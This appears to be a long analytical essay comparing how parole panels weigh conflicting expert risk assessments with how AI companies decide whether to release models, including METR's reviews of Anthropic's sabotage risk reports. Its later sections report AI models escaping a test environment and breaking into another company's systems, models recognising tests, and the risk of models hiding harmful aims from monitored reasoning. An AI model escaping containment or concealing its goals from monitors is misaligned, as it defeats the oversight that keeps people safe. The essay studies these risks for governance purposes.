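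Even when the facts are disputed, a panel is safer starting from something neither side contests. In *Danny Osborne, R (on the application of) v Parole Board* (2022), a panel had to decide whether a prisoner had assaulted his former partner while on licence. He denied it and said strangers had attacked him. The panel noted that he and his former partner both had injuries from the same night, that his story did not explain the bite marks on his body, and that an apparently independent witness had described her bruised eye. Mrs Justice Collins Rice upheld the finding in the High Court. The panel had asked which account explained the injuries, rather than simply believing one of them.

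### The Wells test

In *R (Wells) v Parole Board* (2019), Mark Wells was serving an indeterminate sentence for robbery. According to Casemine's *High Court Clarifies Legal Standards for Parole Board Risk Assessments*, expert assessments had put his risk of violence at low to moderate if he stayed off drink and drugs. The panel refused to release him and appeared to want him to be entirely "offence free", which the law did not require. It also engaged too little with the expert evidence. The High Court quashed the refusal and ordered a fresh hearing.

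The case is better known for how Mr Justice Saini approached irrationality. Under the traditional test, which the court in the Worboys case applied, a decision is irrational if it so defies logic or accepted moral standards that no sensible person could have reached it. That test is hard to apply to parole decisions, since a refusal to release a violent offender is seldom outrageous. Saini took a more practical approach and asked whether the conclusion followed from the evidence or whether there was an unexplained gap or leap in the reasoning. He presented this as another way to apply the traditional test, not a replacement for it, and judges must still allow for the panel's expertise.

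His question resembles the one American courts ask when they look for an "analytical gap" in an expert's report, except that the judge looks for the gap in the panel's reasoning. Suppose experts say that a prisoner is safe as long as he stays sober. A panel may still refuse release because it expects him to relapse, but it has to point to evidence, such as a positive drug test or a failed earlier release. If it cites only his convictions, it hasn't explained why it expects a relapse, which is the step the experts disputed.

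Saini also held that a panel has a stronger duty to give reasons when it rejects expert evidence. The Parole Board's *Application for Reconsideration by the Secretary of State* (2021) explains that the main purpose of the duty is to let a court see whether the panel made a mistake. Without reasons, a prisoner would have a right to challenge the decision but no effective way to do so. The need for reasons is greater when the panel rejects an expert opinion, because it has been given a reasoned answer and has chosen a different one.

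### How later decisions have applied Wells

Parole decisions can also go through *reconsideration*, an internal review by a Parole Board member who was not on the panel. In *Application for Reconsideration by Ali* (2021), the prisoner had killed someone by driving at about 70 mph in a 40 mph zone. While on bail, he had driven at more than 140 mph on a motorway. Every professional witness supported his release, but the panel refused it.

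The reviewer, Michael Topolski, considered himself bound by *Wells* and still upheld the refusal. The panel had accepted that the supervision plan was robust. But it thought that nobody had properly assessed whether Ali needed more work on the causes of his offending, and it doubted that he could put what he had learned into practice. It also noted that some of the witnesses who supported release were unsure he would commit to further therapy. The panel could disagree with all the professionals partly because it had relied on their own doubts and explained its reasoning.

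The duty protects the public as well. In the 2021 case that the minister brought, a panel had ordered the release of Jelley, who had wounded three bystanders. The panel recorded that the probation service rated him a medium risk of violent reoffending and a high risk of serious harm, but it found his risk to be "no more than minimal". The reviewer criticised the panel for never explaining whether it accepted those ratings or what it meant by "minimal". The panel also predicted an "elevated" risk of a third recall and did not reconcile this with its view that he would probably comply with his licence, though both statements might be defensible.

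The same reviewer rejected some of the minister's other complaints. A panel has to explain the choices that matter, but it doesn't have to address every point in the file. This panel did not have to adopt every risk factor in the probation report, and it had no duty to question the probation officer again to help the minister's case.

Jelley's panel used the words "no more than minimal" more than three years before they became the statutory test. This gives some support to the government's claim that the new test clarified existing practice, although one panel's wording can't show how others decided.

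Later courts do not appear to have narrowed *Wells* much. A Divisional Court adopted Saini's approach in 2022, and the Parole Board was still telling its members in 2025 that they had a "heightened duty" when going against experts. The main constraint on *Wells* is the deference to the panel that was always part of the test. The reviewer in Jelley's case quoted the traditional, stricter wording, and Mrs Justice Eady also relied on the Board's expertise when she ruled against the minister in 2026. A panel's decision should usually survive review if the panel explains it clearly, even if the judge would have decided differently.

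### When a minister refuses to follow the Board

The minister can refuse to follow a Parole Board recommendation to move a prisoner to an open prison. In *Stephen Wynne v Justice Secretary* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2023), all six professionals who gave evidence supported such a move for Wynne, who was serving a life sentence for murder. The Board recommended the move in February 2022. The minister refused it in April, and Wynne asked the High Court to review the refusal.

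Courts accept that a minister may disagree with the Board, but how good his reasons must be depends on what he disagrees about. In *Kumar, R (On the Application Of) v The Secretary of State for Justice*, the court noted that he needs very good reasons to reject facts that a panel found after an oral hearing, particularly if they depended on its view of the witnesses. He has more freedom to disagree about the level of risk. A ruling summarised by the New Law Journal requires him to separate the two questions. He should start from the panel's facts and may then reach his own view of the risk, while giving appropriate respect to the Board's.

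Suppose a panel hears from a prisoner and an officer and finds that the prisoner did not threaten the officer. A minister who has only read the papers can't simply assume that the prisoner made a threat. But the minister could accept the finding and still think an open prison too risky because the prisoner absconded from one five years ago.

Tribunals draw the same line between findings and conclusions when they assess experts, and it has the same weakness here. A panel's view of the risk also depends partly on having watched the prisoner answer questions. If the panel thought he would ask for help before he relapsed, it is hard to tell whether that was a finding of fact about him or a forecast.

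The minister's own staff may also disagree with each other. In *Sean Allen v Secretary of State for Justice* (2024), officials in the ministry had reached different conclusions about a prisoner's transfer, and the court had to consider how that affected the decision's rationality and the reasons for it. The judge treated this as an apparently new point. Officials should be free to argue while they prepare advice, and a minister cannot be expected to answer every draft. But if an official with relevant expertise agreed with the Board for reasons the final decision does not address, the reasoning in *Ashworth* suggests that the minister ought to explain why that official was wrong.

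### American deference to an agency's own experts

American courts reviewing government agencies can ask for much less explanation. In *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989), environmental groups wanted the Army Corps of Engineers to do another environmental study before finishing a dam in Oregon. They relied on a memorandum by two state biologists and a federal soil survey, which suggested the dam would do more harm downstream than the Corps had expected. The Corps's experts examined both documents and thought the groups had exaggerated their importance.

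The US Supreme Court unanimously sided with the Corps. Justice Stevens wrote that when specialists disagree, an agency must be free to rely on the reasonable opinions of its own qualified experts, even if a court would find the other side more persuasive. But he said judges must still read the record carefully and satisfy themselves that the agency had made a reasoned decision, rather than defer automatically.

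This deference assumes that the agency's experts are competent, that they considered the opposing evidence, and that the legislature wanted the agency to make the technical choice. It also assumes that the experts would have told the agency if its plan were bad. This last assumption is the most doubtful, because the Corps wanted to build the dam and paid the people who judged the objections to it. In the experiment described earlier, forensic experts' scores shifted towards the side that hired them.

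*Marsh* would be a poor model for release hearings because the prison service, which employs psychologists, is on one side of the case. If courts let it rely on them whenever competent experts disagreed, the state would win nearly every such dispute. English judges instead defer to the parole panel, which has heard both sides and does not have to defend either expert. The appeal court in *DeVeau* similarly refused to make a trial judge defer to the hospital.

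### What to put in the decision

The Parole Board's 2025 guidance divides a panel's reasons into four sections: the past, the present, the future and the conclusion. The panel starts with the offence, using an independent account as well as the prisoner's. It then assesses how far he has changed. As part of this, it gives its own view of what he might do, to whom, how likely it is and how soon, and reconciles that view with the professionals' assessments. Next, it considers whether the release plan would work. In the conclusion, it applies the legal test in its exact statutory words and introduces no new evidence.

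If experts disagree, the panel must give "full reasons" for preferring one. Panels should aim to be succinct, which the guidance distinguishes from being short. A reader who has never seen the file should be able to follow the decision. The Parole Board's *Top Ten Decision Writing Tips* (2025) also has members check that they have briefly included the evidence for and against each contention, which helps prevent them from quoting only the half of a report that suits the result.

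Panels should also state exactly how much weight they gave to disputed evidence. Osborne's panel wrote that it had placed "only minimal weight" on some unproven allegations. When he complained, the internal reviewer decided that the panel's reasons, read fairly, meant it had placed no weight on the allegations. The panel could have avoided the argument by stating whether it had discounted the allegations or set them aside.

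### Two ways to reject evaluator C

Suppose the hypothetical tribunal has decided to release the patient on conditions. C could not explain the step from the instrument's 12% to an estimate of 40%. The tribunal might write:

> The tribunal heard from three experts. It preferred A and B, who were impressive witnesses, to C, whose estimate was out of line with theirs and unduly pessimistic. The patient presented well and accepts that he needs medication. The tribunal is satisfied that he can be released safely.

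A court would probably quash that decision. This version has a much better chance:

> C puts the risk of serious violence within two years at 40%, A at 5% and B at 10%. The tribunal accepts C's account of the recent fight and the figure of 12% from the structured instrument, but not C's increase of that figure to 40%. C reasoned that any violence on the ward means the patient's old pattern is returning, but neither of two similar scuffles in earlier years led to serious violence. When the tribunal put this to C, C could not explain why the latest fight was different. The tribunal gives little weight to the agreement between A and B, because both relied on the same earlier report. The fight remains a concern, and the risk might exceed 15% if the patient lived alone. But he will live in a staffed hostel where a nurse will watch him take his medication, and all three experts agreed that this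 would reduce his risk considerably. The tribunal finds that, on these conditions, the risk is below 15%.

| Point | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| C's opinion | Calls it pessimistic without stating it | States the estimate and the reasoning behind it |
| C's findings | Ignores them | Accepts the fight and the 12% |
| Reason for rejecting C | C disagrees with A and B | C's own findings do not support a particular step |
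| C's chance to answer | Not mentioned | Records the question and C's failure to answer it |
| Support from A and B | Counts heads | Allows for their common source |
| Link to the legal test | Announces that release is safe | Explains why the risk is below the threshold despite the fight |

The first version repeats the error in *Ashworth*. C also knew that the patient presented well and accepted medication, so neither fact shows why C was wrong.

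The second version is weakest at its last step. The experts agreed that the hostel would reduce the risk "considerably", but the tribunal doesn't say how much the fight had raised it or how far the hostel would lower it. A lawyer opposing release would challenge this under *Wells*. The tribunal could strengthen its decision by asking each expert for an estimate based on the actual release plan.

### Reasons composed after the decision

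A tribunal could decide on instinct and write its reasons afterwards. If it had decided before the hearing to release the patient, it could still have written the second version, as long as it asked C the right question. A capable writer could also have justified refusing release on much the same evidence, by stressing that the 12% figure does not include the recent fight and that nobody has tested the hostel plan. Better writing guidance from the Board makes an instinctive decision easier to present as reasoned.

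A reviewing court can't know what the panel members actually thought, so it will miss a false explanation that is coherent and fits the evidence. It can still catch a document that the panel ignored, a quotation that leaves out the part of a report that counts against the decision, a contradiction such as the one in Jelley's case, or a reason that the rejected expert had already answered. A panel that decided by instinct therefore has to address the best evidence against its decision to satisfy a careful judge, and trying to do so may change some members' minds.

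Judges are also wary of reasons first given after a decision is challenged. In *Ashworth*, the tribunal's chairman later made a witness statement explaining that the tribunal had not found Croy impressive and had carefully considered Heads's report. He still did not say whether it had considered the other doctors' reports, and the court did not uphold the decision. The English Court of Appeal held in *Ermakov*, a 1996 housing case, that late evidence may clarify the original reasons but should not fundamentally change them. Similarly, American courts require an agency to defend its decision on the grounds it gave at the time, under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943).

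Records from the hearing make these rules easier to enforce. The judge in *Ashworth* learned the tribunal's unwritten reason for not waiting from notes taken by H's solicitor. A panel could create its own record by having each member write down a provisional estimate and the main reason for it before the discussion begins.

The timing of the draft matters too, because a panel can change its mind much more easily before it has announced that the patient can leave. The Parole Board requires every panel member to approve the written decision and gives them two working days to return the draft. If a member drafting the paragraph that rejects C can offer no reason beyond the word "pessimistic", the panel should reopen the question.

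## Who decides whether an AI model is released

The company that builds an AI model usually decides whether to release it, and makes money if it does. The company also hires or invites the evaluators, sets the release threshold and decides how much each assessment counts. A parole panel, by contrast, earns nothing by releasing a prisoner, and a court can quash its decision.

### The companies' own procedures

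OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, separates advice from decisions fairly clearly on paper. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff test new models for three dangerous abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. A Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, then recommends what safeguards a model needs. Top management can approve or reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

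The framework has two thresholds for each ability. Before release, a model that reaches the lower one, "High", needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. No number defines "sufficiently", so OpenAI has as much discretion in applying it as a parole panel has in applying "minimal".

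The company can also change the test. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after its model Astra had neared the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached that threshold. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI must halt development of such a model until it has specified good enough safeguards, but OpenAI writes that specification and judges whether it has met it. Parliament also changed the parole test, but the Parole Board could not have changed it itself.

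OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework by the end of November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before it is released to the public. It adds that OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, but does not make clear whether the group sees every case.

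It is also unclear who does the evaluating. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the 2024 version, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision together. Before releasing a model, they had to share their decision and the evidence, including any outside feedback, with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic set up the trust, a small group of people with no financial stake in the company, to choose a growing share of its directors. The trust influences releases mostly through its choice of directors, and the 2024 policy gave it no veto over them.

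Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, a model that reaches one of the company's capability thresholds can become generally available only after a company governance body accepts the argument that the model is safe.

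All three companies leave themselves a choice about whether to use outside evaluators. Anthropic and Google DeepMind use outside evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI does so "when available and feasible" (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026).

None of these procedures gives an outside evaluator a veto. If three evaluators disagreed about a model as sharply as A, B and C disagree about the hypothetical patient, management could side with any of them. OpenAI is a little like the justice minister, who may refuse a Parole Board recommendation to move a prisoner to an open prison, though the minister has to defend his reasons in court if the prisoner challenges them. OpenAI has committed to publishing its reasoning for major releases, but it is less certain that outsiders would learn of advice it had rejected.

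### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. When they release a model, they must also report the extent to which they involved outside evaluators, but the act doesn't require them to involve any.

OpenAI complies through a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which overlaps with the Preparedness Framework. When OpenAI (2026) published the new document in May, it described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". A regulator may have trouble enforcing those extra practices. Anthropic also has two documents. The blogger thezvi says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this shows the company will write one submission for the law and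 another "for real". That may be unfair, since a company has ordinary legal reasons to promise a regulator only what it is sure it can deliver. But anyone checking a release decision needs to know which document governed it.

The European Union asks for more in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can choose to sign as a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their riskiest models, with exceptions such as when a company has looked for a qualified evaluator and found none. They must also send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies accepting the remaining risk and describes how they decided to proceed. This requirement is quite close to a tribunal's duty to give reasons, except that the public may see only a summary.

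Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act against these companies. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, order a company to restrict or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The Commission will more often be acting on a model that people already use, whereas a court that quashes a parole decision usually does so before the prisoner is released.

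An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit whether they have complied with it. They must also publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. But a compliance audit does not establish whether a model is dangerous, so an auditor could truthfully confirm that a company had followed its procedures even if the auditor thought releasing the model was reckless.

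This may explain why NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported that no law yet requires third-party evaluations. That is roughly right for tests of the models themselves, because the European code binds only companies that sign it and the Illinois audit does not cover such tests.

SB 813, a California bill from 2025, proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have some protection if someone sued them for harm. AB 1405, another California bill from that year, proposed a state register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct. SB 813 would give companies a reason to seek an outside opinion, but it could also reward them for choosing the most lenient certifier. A register would not prevent that unless the state removed auditors who were too lenient.

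Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary, and a company that breaks its pledge faces embarrassment but no legal penalty. According to NPR's summary, the companies' main pledges are to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices.

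### Evaluators with an employee's access

Outside evaluators have mostly tested models through the kind of remote access that customers have. This lets them learn how a model responds to their questions, but not whether the company's monitoring works or how much freedom its staff give the model.

In an *embedded assessment*, independent evaluators usually work inside the company's offices, with access to its internal systems, staff and documents similar to an employee's. Charnock and colleagues describe two early examples:

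- In March 2026, one person from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own). METR found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about.
- In July and August, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They were investigating how OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

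The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators. Charnock and colleagues say that such evaluators should see whatever employees doing similar work can see, and that the company should have to give a specific reason for refusing anything else they ask for. The evaluators should work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every three months.

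The company should see each report before publication and may remove sensitive information, but the evaluator should keep *editorial control*, which means that the company can't delete a finding merely because it is unfavourable. The evaluator should also tell readers whether a deletion matters to the conclusions. These rules address a problem that courts know well, which is that a prisoner's lawyers can commission a report and never show it to the panel if it turns out to be unfavourable.

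Serious or unresolved concerns should go first to a named senior employee, and then to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. If that fails, particularly serious concerns should go to an appropriate government body. The company should publish which recommendations it will adopt.

These proposals would give evaluators a way to be heard but no power to stop a release. The last step also depends on a government body with the authority to act, which the European Union has and the United States largely lacks. The paper concentrates on the risks of using AI inside the company, so an evaluator might be well placed to criticise the monitoring but know little about whether the model is safe to release to the public.

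Companies have reasons to resist giving outside evaluators employee-like access. An outsider in the office may see trade secrets or evidence of misconduct, and employees have to spend time answering questions. thezvi argues that the promise of such access has already shrunk for such reasons. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting and supervising evaluators and limiting what they can take away. Some of these precautions would also make it easier for a company to steer an evaluator away from a problem.

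### What evaluators report about their dependence

Several evaluators spoke to NPR about working for companies that can refuse them access. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, said the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms.

The shortage of time for evaluation is easiest to document. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate Astra, but received four and cut back what it tested. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted suggests an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. The Parole Board, by comparison, expects a typical risk assessment of one prisoner to take at least five days' work. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which also studies what models can do, put the usual notice before a public release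 at 10 to 14 days and expected it to get worse.

Money and friendship can also influence risk assessments. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies, though it takes no other payment from them or their employees. It shares a research centre with some of the companies' staff, and people on one project had close personal relationships with other staff. These ties probably have some effect, since a 15-minute meeting with a lawyer was enough to shift the scores of forensic experts in the experiment.

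METR's openness at least lets readers decide what to discount. Anthropic's embedded evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture are a more awkward case, because Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies. Neither company's press release about the evaluation mentioned this possible conflict. NPR had found the link anyway, so it was hardly secret, but the press releases should have disclosed it because an evaluator with a second contract at stake has more to lose by publishing bad news.

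Excluding everyone with a connection to the AI companies would leave few people to do the work. Only a few dozen organisations in the world do it, according to Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and AI evaluation, pointed out that anyone with the right expertise has probably had contact with the companies. English parole panels also draw on a small pool of psychologists, but many of them write for both sides, which gives them some protection because no single client controls their access to prisoners. An AI evaluator that offends OpenAI may lose its early access to OpenAI's models, which no other company can provide.

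### The company compared with a court

| Question | Release of a person | Release of an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the burden of proof? | It varies. An English panel must be satisfied that the risk is minimal, while some American states must prove danger. | Company policies call for evidence of adequate safeguards, but the company decides whether the evidence is good enough. |
| Does the decision-maker have a stake? | No financial stake, though a release that goes wrong brings public blame | Yes, in revenue, the share price and its position against rivals |
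| Who is owed reasons? | The parties, normally in writing | The AI Office, if the company signed the European code. California requires a public report. |
| Can anyone appeal? | The person and the state can seek review, and victims have done so successfully. | The board may reverse the decision and the Commission can intervene, but the public has no ordinary right of appeal. |
| Can release be undone? | Often, by recall to prison or hospital | Yes, if the model runs only on the company's computers. If others can download it, no. |

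The second row probably matters most, as the threshold formula from the running example, D ÷ (D + R), shows. Here D is the loss from delaying a safe model and R is the loss from releasing a harmful one. If R is 19 times D for society as a whole, the threshold is 5%. If the company bears all of the loss from delay but only a tenth of the harm from release, because most of the victims are strangers, its own R is only 1.9 times D and its threshold rises to about 34%. A company acting rationally in its own interest could then release a model with a 20% risk of disaster.

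The real figures are unknown, and a disaster might ruin the company too. But the calculation explains why legal liability matters even though it comes after the harm. If victims can recover their losses, the company bears more of R and its threshold moves back towards 5%.

### Where the comparison breaks down

In *Addington*, the Supreme Court demanded strong proof from the state mainly to protect the patient's liberty, since a patient kept in hospital needlessly loses years of his life. That reason does not apply to an AI model, which has no liberty interest and so need not be given the benefit of the doubt for its own sake. A regulator could put the whole burden of proof on the company without the injustice of making a harmless person prove that he is harmless.

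Delaying a release can also do harm. A model that is good at finding security flaws could help a hospital protect its records or help a criminal steal them, so the same hospital might suffer from either the release or the delay. At a parole hearing, the prisoner and the state can each argue a side. When a company decides whether to release a model, most of the people who would benefit or suffer are absent, and the company's sales forecasts are a poor guide to either group's interests.

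Refusing to release an AI model also protects the public less than refusing to release a dangerous prisoner. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, before the question of releasing them to customers had come up. So for some risks, the important decision is whether to train a model or let staff use it.

AI evaluators have an easier job than parole assessors in one respect, because a company can run a model through thousands of trials, while nobody can release the same prisoner a thousand times to see what he does. But models increasingly recognise tests. NPR quoted a public statement by the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, who warned that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" when they believe nobody is watching. A prisoner who is good at impressing psychologists poses a similar problem for a parole board, and more interviews of the same kind won't solve it.

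### Anthropic's pause and the rules its chief executive wants

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced two delays. The company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to Scripps News. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reported that it postponed some launches because its safeguards against misuse were not strong enough. Anthropic had also postponed the early training of its next model from November to January. Some coverage conflated the two delays. Nolan (2026), for example, is mainly about the training delay but is headlined *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

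Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the training delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. The company is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, beyond the dozens it had already moved. It will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to help develop the next one.

The announcement is some evidence that a company with a large stake can still hold a model back. Anthropic had gone public only 11 days earlier, raising $81 billion, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Nolan reported that its shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. The announcement therefore did not cost shareholders anything that morning, though investors might react differently to a year-long delay.

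In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defends Anthropic's strategy of staying at the front of the field so that its safety practices spread to rivals. He considers a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also believes that AI can be built safely, and promises that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain how Anthropic would discover that it was wrong. This is a good objection, because the people who would have to notice the mistake are the ones who hold the belief.

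Amodei does not ask the public to rely on that promise. He proposes a law for the companies with the most advanced models, based on five principles. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the details:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release, and would report serious incidents.
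2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of human control. Regulators could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
3. Every such company would host embedded evaluators, under a system similar to bank supervision.
4. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance its next frontier models, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
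5. Regulators could stop companies from training or releasing models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match.

He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and opposes weakening companies' liability for harm.

The second principle would change the comparison with courts most, because someone other than the company could refuse release. The first would cover the stage at which the Hugging Face attack happened. Under the fifth, the company would no longer set the threshold, but the essay gives no values, so an agency would have to choose them. The agency would face the same difficulty as a parole panel working out what "minimal" means.

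Anthropic has an interest in these rules, because a company that has already slowed down gains if the law makes its competitors slow down too. That is a reason to check the proposal carefully, but the case for an outside decision-maker does not depend on Amodei's motives. On a more practical point, thezvi questions whether mandatory reports and audits would be effective, since a company that wanted to game them probably could. The power to block a model would help only if the regulator had its own evaluators, or others who could safely give it bad news.

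American states have enacted parts of the first two principles. California requires large developers to disclose their assessments of catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents, and Illinois requires the annual audit. But the waiting period and the regulator's power to block a model are still proposals in the United States. According to Diario TI, Amodei presents Anthropic's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, so Anthropic can decide when to end the pause it began.

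## How conflicting evaluations of AI models have been handled

Outsiders can rarely follow a dispute between an AI company and its evaluators. One exception is the exchange between Anthropic and the evaluator METR about Anthropic's risk reports. A *risk report* is a developer's written argument about how much risk its models pose. An *external review* is an outside organisation's assessment of that argument or of the models themselves.

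METR reviewed Anthropic's reports in October 2025, March 2026 and May 2026. It agreed with the main conclusion each time, but by the third review it no longer thought Anthropic's evidence was good enough to support the conclusion.

### October 2025: Claude Opus 4 and 4.1

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk of *sabotage*, meaning that a model acts on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. Customers were already using the models, and Anthropic treated the report as practice for the arguments it would need to make about more powerful models.

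The conclusion rested largely on the claims that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide evidence of its actions while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepted the first claim and mostly accepted the other two. Its main objection was to how much Anthropic relied on checking the reasoning the model writes as it works for signs of bad intentions. METR thought training could have taught the model to pursue a harmful aim, or to recognise a test, without writing anything about it, so finding no such signs would be less reassuring than Anthropic supposed. METR still thought this unlikely to create much risk, because Opus 4's capabilities were limited.

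METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not pushed the model to make its written reasoning look innocent. Anthropic first replied that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones in an earlier draft of its review, and three significant issues and nine minor ones in the final version.

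METR had less success checking Anthropic's answers with employees who had not seen them, and had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account matched Anthropic's answers, which is mildly reassuring, but one volunteer's account is not enough to confirm them for the whole company.

Anthropic published METR's review and a critical review by one of its own teams. Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with both reviews but did not accept every concern, and they published without waiting for consensus. That was reasonable for a practice exercise about models already in use, but it would be harder to defend if a release depended on one of the disputed points.

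### March 2026: sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic again concluded that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible, this time for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed. Anthropic had examined eight ways sabotage might lead to a catastrophe, and METR accepted its assessment of five and mostly accepted the other three. One of Anthropic's four general claims was that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests, but METR marked that claim "Uncertain".

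METR had two major objections. It thought the tests of the model's intentions were weaker evidence than Anthropic claimed, because the model might have recognised them as tests and because they had missed some minor misbehaviour that was found elsewhere. It also thought Anthropic had not shown convincingly what the model was unable to do. Anthropic had relied mainly on a small survey of its own staff to show this.

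Anthropic settled some smaller points by sharing more information privately. For example, it told METR that one set of experiments on hidden side tasks had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at such tasks than the report indicated. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments contained errors nobody had caught. Both reactions were sensible, because an evaluator's mistake can make one finding less worrying and still be a reason to trust the others less.

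On 3 March, Anthropic sent METR a revised report, which METR reviewed separately. METR also wrote that it was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

### May 2026: automated research

Anthropic next claimed that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. The danger is that AI might speed up research, including research on AI itself, so much that people couldn't keep it safe. Anthropic's main evidence was a survey that asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

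METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults with the survey. The most serious was that the lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so employees who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would have given the same answer. In the running example, A, B and C, who estimated 5%, 10% and 40%, would all have chosen "Unlikely", and the tribunal would have thought they agreed.

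Five of the 16 employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and decided that they had answered a different question or changed their minds. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly given the lower answer. An accurate summary would have been that 15 employees put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not answer directly.

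It was sensible to check that these employees had understood the question. But Anthropic followed up only with those whose answers implied more risk, so any misreadings that made the risk seem lower went uncorrected. METR considered this a minor issue. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, though it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

METR also saw gaps in the argument itself. AI could make research much faster without replacing every researcher, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction. Anthropic had assumed, without giving reasons, that AI would automate AI research before it automated other dangerous fields.

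METR therefore judged the parts of the case separately. It agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, but was uncertain whether this was enough to make the risk low. It still agreed, for other reasons, that the risk was very low. Courts separate the parts of an argument in the same way when they accept an expert's findings but reject the conclusion.

Those reasons came mostly from outside the report. METR had its own test results, and people had used the model for months without credible reports that it had automated any dangerous field. METR (2026) wrote that it "would likely disagree" with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report.

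METR expected Anthropic to correct its description of the survey, and wrote a second version of the review on that assumption. The correction would resolve one significant issue and one minor one, but the objections to the survey's design and to the wider argument would remain.

### Why a panel cannot wait for experience after release

METR published all three reviews after the models they covered had been released. A panel deciding whether to release a model has no record of public use to consult.

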